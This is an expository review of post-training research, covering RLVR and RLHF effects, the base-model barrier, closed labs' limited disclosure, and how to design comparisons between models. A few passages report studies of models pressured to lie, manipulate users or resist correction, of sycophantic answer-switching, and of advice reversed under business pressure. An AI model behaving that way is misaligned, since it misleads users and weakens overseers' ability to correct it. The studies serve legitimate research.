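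According to the formula for the optimum, a reward for correct answers should make them more common on every problem, so it does not predict that the model will lose the ability to solve B. That loss comes from sampling. If training draws eight answers per problem, the model has an 85 per cent chance of getting B wrong every time. When that happens, B gives no signal about which answers to reinforce, but updates for other problems still change the parameters that B depends on.

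Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern with RLVR across several model families, in mathematics, coding and problems with images. In one experiment they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, with no SFT beforehand, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
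|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success on the first attempt rose sharply, while success within 256 attempts (pass@256) slowly fell. The fall was modest, and part of it may come from overtraining on a small set, since the model had been through the 2,000 problems about 29 times by the last step. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three matched the base model or scored very slightly above it on pass@256 for the new problems. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but none of the six algorithms clearly extended it.

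On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, another RLVR-trained version of the model solved 19 with repeated sampling. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Some of these successes could be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of finding the right answer within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could guess and read its successful solutions to the hardest of the rest. They found sound reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case.

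It can be hard to judge whether a solution is sound. One that the paper presents as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then makes a second error of 100 that cancels the first. The coding results are stronger evidence on this point, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In coding, too, the starting models did better than the further-trained ones when allowed many attempts, although the starting models had already been post-trained.

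SFT on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by R1, and the resulting model outperformed its base model by a wide margin at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested. Later training can therefore extend what a model can solve, at least when the training data contain methods the model would rarely produce on its own.

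### Does the starting point decide the result?

SFT before reinforcement learning may cause some of the sharpening. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026), a Harvard team trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR to checkpoints saved along the way. Without SFT, RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. From a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed. When the team used SFT first, most of the gain in pass@32 came during SFT, and RLVR then slightly reduced pass@32 while still raising pass@1.

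The Harvard team concludes that sharpening comes largely from the SFT stage, but Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics without any SFT. The number of attempts may explain part of the disagreement. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and the Harvard team stopped at 32.

The base models also differed. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included text from instruct models, which may have had an effect similar to SFT. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. The Harvard models had much less pretraining and more room to improve. RLVR helped them less on harder competition problems, and adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the benefit of RLVR more than making the model four times larger did.

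The format of SFT examples may matter more than their reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on eight short sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, written in the format they wanted. They then trained it on school mathematics with RLVR. The model solved 69.3 per cent of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7 per cent when SFT had used thousands of correct solutions and 35.0 per cent without SFT.

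The model cannot have learned how to solve the test problems from just eight sums. It probably learned mainly how to lay out its answers, since the scoring program accepted only a particular format. With 32 attempts, even the model without SFT solved 80.1 per cent of the problems, and the others scored less than 10 percentage points higher. This supports the superficial hypothesis as an account of a short SFT stage, but the experiment used one small model and one test. It does not show how much of the reasoning came from pretraining and how much from RLVR.

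### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that the starting point can limit what reinforcement learning achieves. Its simplified language model must produce one exact answer of N tokens, choosing each token from v options. Training adjusts only the final layer, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of answers that training must score grows in proportion to 1/α, which is v^N when the base model is no better than chance.

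Suppose each answer has 20 tokens, with 10 options for each token. The base model gives the right answer at least 1 per cent of the time on 95 per cent of questions, and guesses blindly on the rest. Reducing the error rate to just above 5 per cent takes on the order of a hundred scored answers, multiplied by a factor that depends on how easily the model can separate right tokens from wrong ones. Getting well below 5 per cent can take about 10^20 scored answers, multiplied by a similar factor. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier, and have proved that in the worst case no other algorithm that learns from such scores avoids it.

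A reward after every token removes most of the difficulty. The model can then find the first token, keep it and search for the second, so the number of checks grows in proportion to v × N, which is 200 in this example.

The barrier is probably less rigid for real models, because most questions can be answered in many wordings and training changes the whole network, so a method learned on one problem may carry over to another. The proof shows what makes learning hard, but not which problems a particular model will never learn to solve.

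Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguished the individual skills a problem requires from the ability to combine them into a complete solution, either of which a base model might lack. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, using each kind at least once.

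Qu gave small models different SFT and then the same RLVR, which rewarded only complete correct solutions. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems for two of the three models:

| SFT before RLVR | Qwen3-1.7B, before | Qwen3-1.7B, after | Gemma-3-1B, before | Gemma-3-1B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
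| Both, then 100 combined problems | 18.0% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Both, then 300 combined problems | 89.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

After separate training, both models could carry out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined problems. RLVR left Qwen3 at zero, so having the skills was not enough for it to learn to combine them. Gemma improved, and Qu found the reason in its training records. Before RLVR, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so there were a few correct solutions for RLVR to reinforce.

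RLVR did more than sharpen these models, since it greatly increased their success within 64 attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how small a model's chance of success must be before it is said to lack the ability, because a model that fails 64 times may still have had a tiny chance of succeeding. In practice, RLVR is limited by whether a correct answer turns up during training.

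The tasks were artificial, and the measure of individual skills was sometimes unreliable. Some models learned the second operation only from combined problems. They used it correctly in full solutions but failed when Qu tested it alone. Qu therefore does not claim that measuring individual skills improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions.

### From checked answers to human preferences

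RLHF shares the main limitation of RLVR, because it too trains the model on its own answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that their worst-case bound also applies when a learned reward model scores the answers. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one to RLVR, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell considerably. If RLHF behaves the same way, the penalty would not protect a model's ability to solve problems it rarely gets right.

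A reward model's graded scores could give RLHF an advantage, because they resemble the partial credit that helped in the experiments by Clay and colleagues. But people often cannot tell which of two failed proofs is closer to being correct, so the scores may not rise with real progress.

The larger difference is that a reward model makes mistakes, and these do the most damage when correct answers are rare. Suppose it gives a high score to 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the language model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, 83 per cent of its high-scoring answers are correct. If it solves the problem 1 per cent of the time, only 16 per cent are. Training that kept only high-scoring answers would still raise accuracy from 1 to 16 per cent, but most of the answers it reinforced would be wrong. An accurate checking program would accept only correct answers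 in both cases.

The few results on preference training also suggest that it adds little to what a model can already do. In the summarising experiment by Kirk and colleagues, best-of-16 beat RLHF, so RLHF did not improve the model beyond what it could already produce in 16 attempts. The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air hardly changed the monitored mathematics score. These results concern first attempts and quality ratings, so they do not rule out gains on problems that a model almost never solves.

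Human feedback can teach a skill from scratch under the right conditions. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without any pretraining. People could tell which of two clumsy attempts was closer to a backflip, so the reward improved long before the robot succeeded. A language model has far more possible outputs, and on a hard problem a rater may be unable to tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one.

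## Why is the amount of RLHF in closed models unknown?

In November 2022, a widely read forum post blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, a language model that OpenAI offered to paying developers. The model strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, and often replied that there was no single answer when asked "are bugs real?". The author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and added a correction. The author had by then spent months discussing the behaviour with dozens of people, none of whom had questioned the explanation.

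Later that month, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers, which listed text-davinci-002 as trained with SFT. OpenAI had trained it on answers written by people and on answers from its own models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI then used a reward model and PPO to train the next model, text-davinci-003. Scale AI, which supplied the human feedback, makes the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* and calls text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model.

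People assumed text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF because OpenAI's documentation called it "InstructGPT", the name the company's 2022 paper had used for models trained with RLHF. OpenAI mentioned in a side note to a blog post that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method", but few people noticed. Outsiders also did not know that text-davinci-002 came from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, so they compared it with the original GPT-3. Some of the differences they saw could have come from pretraining.

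The episode is evidence that SFT on highly rated answers can make a model repetitive, which fits the later stage-by-stage results for open models. But RLHF could still be an indirect cause. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few or none from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies from the answers without being trained with reinforcement learning itself.

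A follow-up in early 2023 compared code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on several requests for random numbers. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when a few tokens get most of it. The RLHF model did not share the preference for 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. But the test used only a handful of prompts, and neither form of training was likely to have much effect on two of them, which imitated the output of a computer program.

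Entropy at a single token also misses repetition over a longer text. OpenAI researchers once trained a model too hard for positive sentiment, and its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model can vary the wording of each sentence and still always reach the same ending. Users similarly complained that text-davinci-003 kept writing rhyming verse when they asked for other kinds of poem. Scale AI considered the model's command of rhyme a notable advance, and found that its summaries were about 65 per cent longer than those of text-davinci-002. RLHF may have caused these differences, but other changes between the two models could have contributed.

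### What companies publish now

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's testing and risks. Most of a card is about behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training and about one on "alignment values training", compared with a total of about 50 pages on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning.

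OpenAI describes its training data in general terms. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Preference comparisons would fit that last category, but so would example answers and conversations with users. The *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify how much each change contributed.

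Anthropic's descriptions are similar. Its *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, refers to a "proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by AI models). In the July card for Claude Opus 5, the entries on training, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on the same page. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between that card's training section and earlier ones.

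Companies sometimes reveal how much hardware they use. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. To calculate the total compute, a reader would also need to know how long the GPUs ran, and to estimate the share used for post-training, they would need separate figures for each stage.

A more detailed account of the data comes from a form that European law requires. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company answered a fixed set of questions about where its data came from. The table compares those answers with what an outsider would need to know to estimate the amount of RLHF:

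| Information | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Output from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models, with no amount |
| Data from people | Work by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals, with no amount |
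| Number of preference comparisons | No entry |
| Training stages and their order | No entry |
| Compute for each stage | No entry |

The figure for text is the top of three size bands, which are too broad to show much about post-training. A million comparisons, each with two answers of 500 tokens, would contain a billion tokens. That is far more than OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but only 0.01 per cent of 10 trillion. OpenAI could have used no comparisons or ten million and still ticked the same box. The form also lets companies leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and does not specify whether these include the answers that a model writes and learns from during reinforcement learning.

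Companies publish much more about what they want their models to do than about how they train them. OpenAI has a Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. These documents help readers judge whether a behaviour is intentional. If a model declines a request it is supposed to decline under its developer's document, the developer probably trained it to do so. But the documents don't show which method the developer used or how much training it took. A developer could teach the same rule through pretraining text, example answers, human comparisons or an AI judge, so two companies with identical rules could use very different amounts of RLHF.

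### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile an index of how much AI companies disclose, using 100 indicators that range from a model's training data to its effects on society. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, with an average of 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Companies disclosed least about a group of subjects that included training data and training compute, both of which bear directly on the amount of RLHF.

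The fall of 17 points overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that this was the first edition to use new indicators, some of which were harder to satisfy. Four companies were also new to the index, namely DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49.

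Some of the decline was real, however. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM reports that 30 per cent of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

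A company could get a perfect score on the Index without revealing how much RLHF it used. Two indicators cover whether a company lists all its training stages and explains the objective of each. Others cover the main sources of human-made data, the instructions and pay given to the people who produce it, and the compute used in the final training run. None of the 100 indicator definitions mentions the number of preference comparisons or the division of compute between pretraining and post-training. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and could have done so without publishing either figure.

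### The case for secrecy

OpenAI left the model's size, data, compute and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Later that year, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* described a wider move away from openness, with OpenAI as its example.

Competition is a serious reason for secrecy, because a good recipe comes from many expensive failures. Amazon's team tried several sets of prompts for Rufus-Air before it found one that did not damage the model's other abilities. Readers of its paper can skip those experiments. Amazon started from another company's open-weight model and may have had little to lose by publishing, but a leading laboratory would be helping its closest rivals.

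Anthropic also limits how effectively Claude helps build frontier language models, for example by designing pretraining pipelines, according to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Users cannot see when these limits apply. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the company says it does not want to speed up the developers most willing to break those terms.

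The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for the details of refusal training. An attacker could use a list of the dangerous requests a developer trained on, with the answers it rewarded, to work out which kinds of request the training missed. Companies may also withhold raw data for privacy, since some of it comes from users' conversations, and they may fear lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention a copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, though copyright risk mainly concerns books and other pretraining material, not labellers' ratings.

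A company could also argue that users learn more from test results than from a description of the training. Someone choosing a model for a hospital needs to know how often it gives dangerous advice, and the number of human comparisons used to train it would not help. This is a good defence of system cards that say more about tests than about training. But tests of a finished model cannot show on their own which part of its training caused its behaviour. Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests either, because companies tend to publish too little about how they ran them.

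These arguments are stronger reasons to withhold prompts, ratings and reward models than to withhold totals. A rival would gain little from learning that a company had used between one and ten million comparisons, and an attacker would gain nothing. Ai2 has released the data and checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3, so full disclosure is technically possible. But Ai2 is a non-profit, and the three companies at the top of the 2025 Index sell mainly to other businesses, so the makers of the most popular chatbots may have more to lose from disclosure.

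### What a company would have to report

A company that wanted to publish a total would still have to choose a measure, since comparisons, training steps, compute and KL divergence can give different answers. It would also have to decide whether to count indirect RLHF. Suppose a developer uses RLHF on one of ten specialist models, then trains a final model to imitate all ten. The final model has not been trained with RLHF directly, but it has learned from a model that has. OpenAI's index accurately described text-davinci-002 as a product of SFT, but that description left open whether indirect RLHF should count.

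Models also change after release. In October, OpenAI published a system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two models already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, less than eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The European summary for GPT-6 Astra covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so one description of the data can apply to several versions with different post-training. An outsider who notices that a model has become more agreeable cannot use the summary to find out what changed.

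Some of the behaviour that users see comes from safeguards added outside the model rather than from its training. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect risky requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not intervene, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do. Someone who tested only Fable 5 might attribute its caution in biology to RLHF, although Mythos 5 had the same training.

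### A blurred starting point

Developers use instruct models to write some of the pretraining data and to select which documents to include, so recent base models have already learned from post-trained ones. This makes the effect of later training harder to isolate.

Selection can have a large effect without adding any new text. Suppose 10 per cent of web pages are clear explanations of the kind an assistant might write. An instruct model rates the pages, and the developer keeps 60 per cent of the explanations but only 20 per cent of everything else. Explanations then make up 25 per cent of the data. A base model trained on this selection will be more likely to explain things like an assistant, even though people wrote every page.

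Alibaba did both for Qwen2.5, and its base model gives in to misleading cues as a post-trained model does. Gupta and colleagues also compared each base model with its instruct version, using the internal pattern that separates questions where a model gives in from questions where it doesn't. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.19 for Qwen2.5 and between 0.04 and 0.10 for the four other families. Even 0.19 is low, and the synthetic data may not be the cause.

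OpenAI states in its European summary that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so its parameters are new. But OpenAI trained it partly on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and other models may have produced examples of instruction following, reasoning and safety. If RLHF made those models more cautious or more flattering, GPT-6 Astra could have learned the same tendency before its own RLHF began. OpenAI does not state in the summary at which stage of training it used the synthetic data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

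Ordinary web pages can have the same effect. OpenAI collected pages for GPT-6 Astra until May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. By then people had posted a lot of chatbot text online, and a developer may not be able to remove all of it. Even a company that never deliberately used synthetic data would probably train its base model on some answers from post-trained models.

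Outsiders could measure the starting point directly if they had access to the base model, but the leading companies no longer offer it. For a few months around the end of 2022, anyone could compare code-davinci-002 with both an SFT model and an RLHF model trained from it. OpenAI withdrew general access to code-davinci-002 in March 2023 and released GPT-4 the same month without offering its base version.

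Open-weight models solve only part of the problem, because researchers can download them and measure their probabilities but may not be able to find out what they were trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Olmo 3 is a fully documented exception, but it was trained partly on output from OpenAI's models, whose post-training is undisclosed.

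### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to more information than it gives the public. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, which is why the GPT-6 Astra summary exists. They must also keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is meant to optimise, the number of data points, and the compute and time that training took. For models that could pose risks across society, the documentation must also describe alignment and fine-tuning where relevant.

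European officials can therefore ask a company how it used RLHF, although the Act does not explicitly require a separate figure for each training stage. The officials must protect trade secrets, so outside researchers will not normally see the answers. An open-weight model can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless it is in the higher-risk category.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and a summary of their risk assessments, but not to describe their post-training. Members of Congress introduced a Foundation Model Transparency Act that drew on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but it has not become law.

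A second California law, which took effect on the same day, covers training data, including data used for fine-tuning. Developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including the number of data points. They may give that number as a general range, and they do not have to report human comparisons separately from other data.

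## What can a comparison of models show, and how should it be designed?

Comparing two finished models can show that they behave differently, but not how much of the difference comes from RLHF. To find that out, a researcher also needs to know how each model behaved before RLHF, but companies rarely give outsiders the base model or an intermediate checkpoint of a closed model. Open-weight models can provide this starting point, although most studies of them measure the effect of DPO or all of post-training rather than RLHF in the narrow sense.

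### Two histories for the same result

Suppose two companies' models play a game in which each player can cooperate or refuse to. Model A cooperates in 80 per cent of games and model B in 60 per cent. A reader might conclude that A's developer did more to train it to cooperate. The table gives two histories that would both produce these results:

| | Base model | Finished model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
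| Model A, first history | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Model B, first history | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Model A, second history | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Model B, second history | 30% | 60% | +30 points |

Training moved A three times as far as B in the first history, and B six times as far as A in the second. The published data are the same in both cases, and playing more games would only make the 80 and the 60 more precise.

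Even if we knew the base rates, we could not tell what RLHF contributed, because the change from the base model reflects all of post-training. In the first history, for example, SFT might have raised A's cooperation from 50 to 85 per cent before RLHF lowered it to 80.

A similar problem affects tests of sycophancy, which often count how many right answers a model drops when the user suggests a wrong one. Yao and colleagues point out that this count mixes the influence of the suggestion with how firmly the model held its answer. They measure the two separately. The gap is the log-odds of the model's own answer against the suggested one, and the push is the part of the gap that the suggestion removes:

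push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. Its instruct version has a gap of 4 and keeps its answer after a push of 3. A count of changed answers makes the instruct model look more resistant, although the suggestion moved it twice as far. Yao and colleagues therefore sort each model's questions into five groups by the original gap, compare different suggestions within each group, and report the push alongside the share of changed answers. The method requires the probability of each answer, which most closed models do not provide.

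### What closed models can support

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with research on closed models.

A company can change a model without changing its name. Scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

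It is hard to tell how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from RLHF, because a chatbot is usually more than a language model. The company may add a hidden system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), web search, a calculator or a filter on the output. Model A might cooperate in 50 per cent of games on its own, and in 80 per cent when a hidden prompt tells it to be fair. An outsider who attributed the difference to RLHF would be mistaking the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

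The information restriction problem is that a closed model usually returns only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the situation, a researcher would compare the probabilities it assigns to "leaves", an unusual but possible filling, and "water", an impossible one. The model's most probable answer may be neither word, so its text may not show how the two compare. Asking the model to state the two probabilities is a different test, because the probabilities it states may not match the ones it computes.

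The three problems affect some kinds of claim more than others:

| Claim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A system did this at least once | Supported | Supported |
| A system found a solution that others can check | Supported | Supported |
| A model behaves in a certain way | Only with stable versions | Supported |
| Two models differ | Only with stable versions and separate access to the language model | Supported |
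| A feature of the design explains the behaviour, judging from outputs | Only after solving all three problems | Supported |
| An internal mechanism explains the behaviour | Not supported | Sometimes supported |

The first row is an existence proof. If a chatbot once gave a user instructions for making a poison, a saved record of the conversation shows that this could happen, whatever the company changes later. The claim that RLHF caused it belongs in the fifth row. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees its versions will stay stable, let alone one that solves all three problems, so claims about the effects of RLHF on closed models cannot be supported.

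The last column overstates what can be shown about RLHF. A researcher with the weights of finished model A can measure its cooperation exactly and repeat the test for years, but cannot tell from those weights whether the base model cooperated 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Michaelov and colleagues address this in the checklist attached to their paper, where they ask anyone who credits a behaviour to a design feature for enough information about the design, including the training data, to rule out other explanations.

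Closed models are still worth studying because they are the ones most people use. Research on whether chatbots change voters' minds, or how they respond to someone in distress, should test the products those people use. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and add that even one confirmed case of harmful behaviour can have immediate consequences.

Version changes are also less of an obstacle to this kind of work than the table suggests. If researchers run the same test every month for a year and keep finding the same bias, they have shown that the bias persists in the company's product, even though no single version was available all year.

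### Three studies

*CogBench*, by Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to explain differences between models. It tested 35 language models on seven experiments from cognitive psychology. The team used a regression to estimate how behaviour varied with each feature of a model, such as its size or whether its developer had used RLHF, while the other features stayed fixed. The regression grouped models derived from the same base model, which partly accounted for their different starting points. RLHF was associated with better "meta-cognition", meaning that a model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. In a separate comparison of averages, models with RLHF were 11.7 per cent closer to human behaviour.

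A regression needs correct data on the models, and data on RLHF were hard to get. Coda-Forno and colleagues correctly recorded text-davinci-002 as having had no RLHF. But they recorded two Vicuna models as having had it, although Vicuna's developers had used only SFT, on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The team gave the two Claude models a third value, for AI feedback, which does not fit a yes-or-no question. They also listed GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never published. They say they used the best knowledge available and that missing information may have made the results less precise.

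Better records alone would not have isolated the effect of RLHF. *CogBench* lists six open-weight models with RLHF, all of which derive from Llama 2 and were also trained on conversations. Two are Vicuna models, so the comparison within families is only between Llama 2 and its Chat versions, which differ by all of Meta's post-training. *CogBench* is reasonable evidence that chat models behaved differently from base models in 2024, but weak evidence that RLHF was the reason. The later and much larger Psych-201 study, which used a different measure, found that post-training made models less like people.

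*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that pressured them to lie, manipulate a user or resist correction, among other things. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated strongly with human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios (r = 0.84). Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Petrova and Burden write that the gap "likely reflects greater investment in alignment training and red-teaming at major labs". Red-teaming means searching for ways to make a model misbehave.

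The study did not measure investment, and its results could have other explanations. For the 19 models with a published capability score, capability explained about 52 per cent of the variation in general alignment. If the closed models were also more capable, some of the gap could come from that, because the averages being compared, 4.05 and 3.41, are not adjusted for capability.

Whether a model is closed is also a poor proxy for how its developer trained it. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 4.49, while the other six closed models averaged 3.73, slightly below the best open ones. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B came seventh overall. Petrova and Burden take this as a sign that enough investment can close the gap, but it could equally mean that the company matters more than whether it releases the weights. The categories are also easily blurred, since the published averages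 match the individual scores only if GPT-OSS 120B counts as closed. Moving it to the open group barely changes the gap, giving averages of 4.07 for closed models and 3.44 for open ones.

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their findings are correlational and that they did not compare training methods. They list a comparison of RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO as future work. Their scores are a useful description of how 24 products behaved, and the sentence about investment is a hypothesis.

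In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) is more careful about the starting point when testing whether business pressure could change a model's advice. In one scenario, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or stop and find the source. Park counted how often each model chose the cautious option, first with neutral wording and then with a prompt that mentioned a financial crisis, shareholders or competitors. A recommendation "reversed" if the model chose the cautious option more than half the time with neutral wording but less than half the time under pressure.

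Park states outright that the reference policies of the two closed models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are unobserved, and so is the "deviation budget", or how far each model can move from its usual behaviour. The study therefore adds Llama 3.1 8B in its base and instruct versions:

| Model | Scenarios where caution was the usual choice | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
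| Llama instruct | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The comparison of the two Llama models supports the claim that Meta's post-training made the model more cautious and its advice harder to reverse. Park notes that the comparison measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and alignment training, so it does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

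It is less clear whether post-training also made the model less responsive to context, because a reversal rate has the same weakness as a count of changed answers. In scenarios where caution was the usual choice, pressure lowered its average probability from 58 to 43 per cent in the base model and from 92 to 82 per cent in the instruct model. These are shifts of about 0.6 and 0.9 in log-odds. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over different sets of scenarios, but it suggests that pressure moved the instruct model at least as far as the base model. The instruct model reversed less often because it started further from the halfway point.

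The same uncertainty applies to the closed models. Park calculates the KL divergence a model must cover to reach an even split. If p is the starting probability of the cautious option, it is

½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

This comes to 0.51 nats when p is 90 per cent and 2.76 nats when p is 99.9 per cent. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the cautious option in all 50 neutral trials of every scenario, but Park estimates that 50 identical answers are compatible with any probability above about 93 per cent. Claude may have reversed less often because its starting probability was higher, or because pressure had less effect on it. Either difference could come from the base model, post-training or something the company added outside the model.

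### Designs that supply a starting point

Park's Llama models are a matched pair, the simplest design that includes a starting point. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well the models in 120 such pairs, from 23 model families, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. But in games that people played only once, post-trained models predicted better about four times as often as base models did.

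With so many pairs, one developer's habits are unlikely to explain the result. But the comparisons are not independent, since models in the same family share data and methods, and the same pair can count once for each type of game. The reported probability of a chance result, below one in 10⁴⁰, is therefore too small, because the calculation counts each comparison as separate evidence. The base models' advantage appeared across all 23 families, which is better evidence. Shapira and colleagues say that each pair isolates the effect of "alignment", by which they mean post-training that typically combines SFT with RLHF or DPO.

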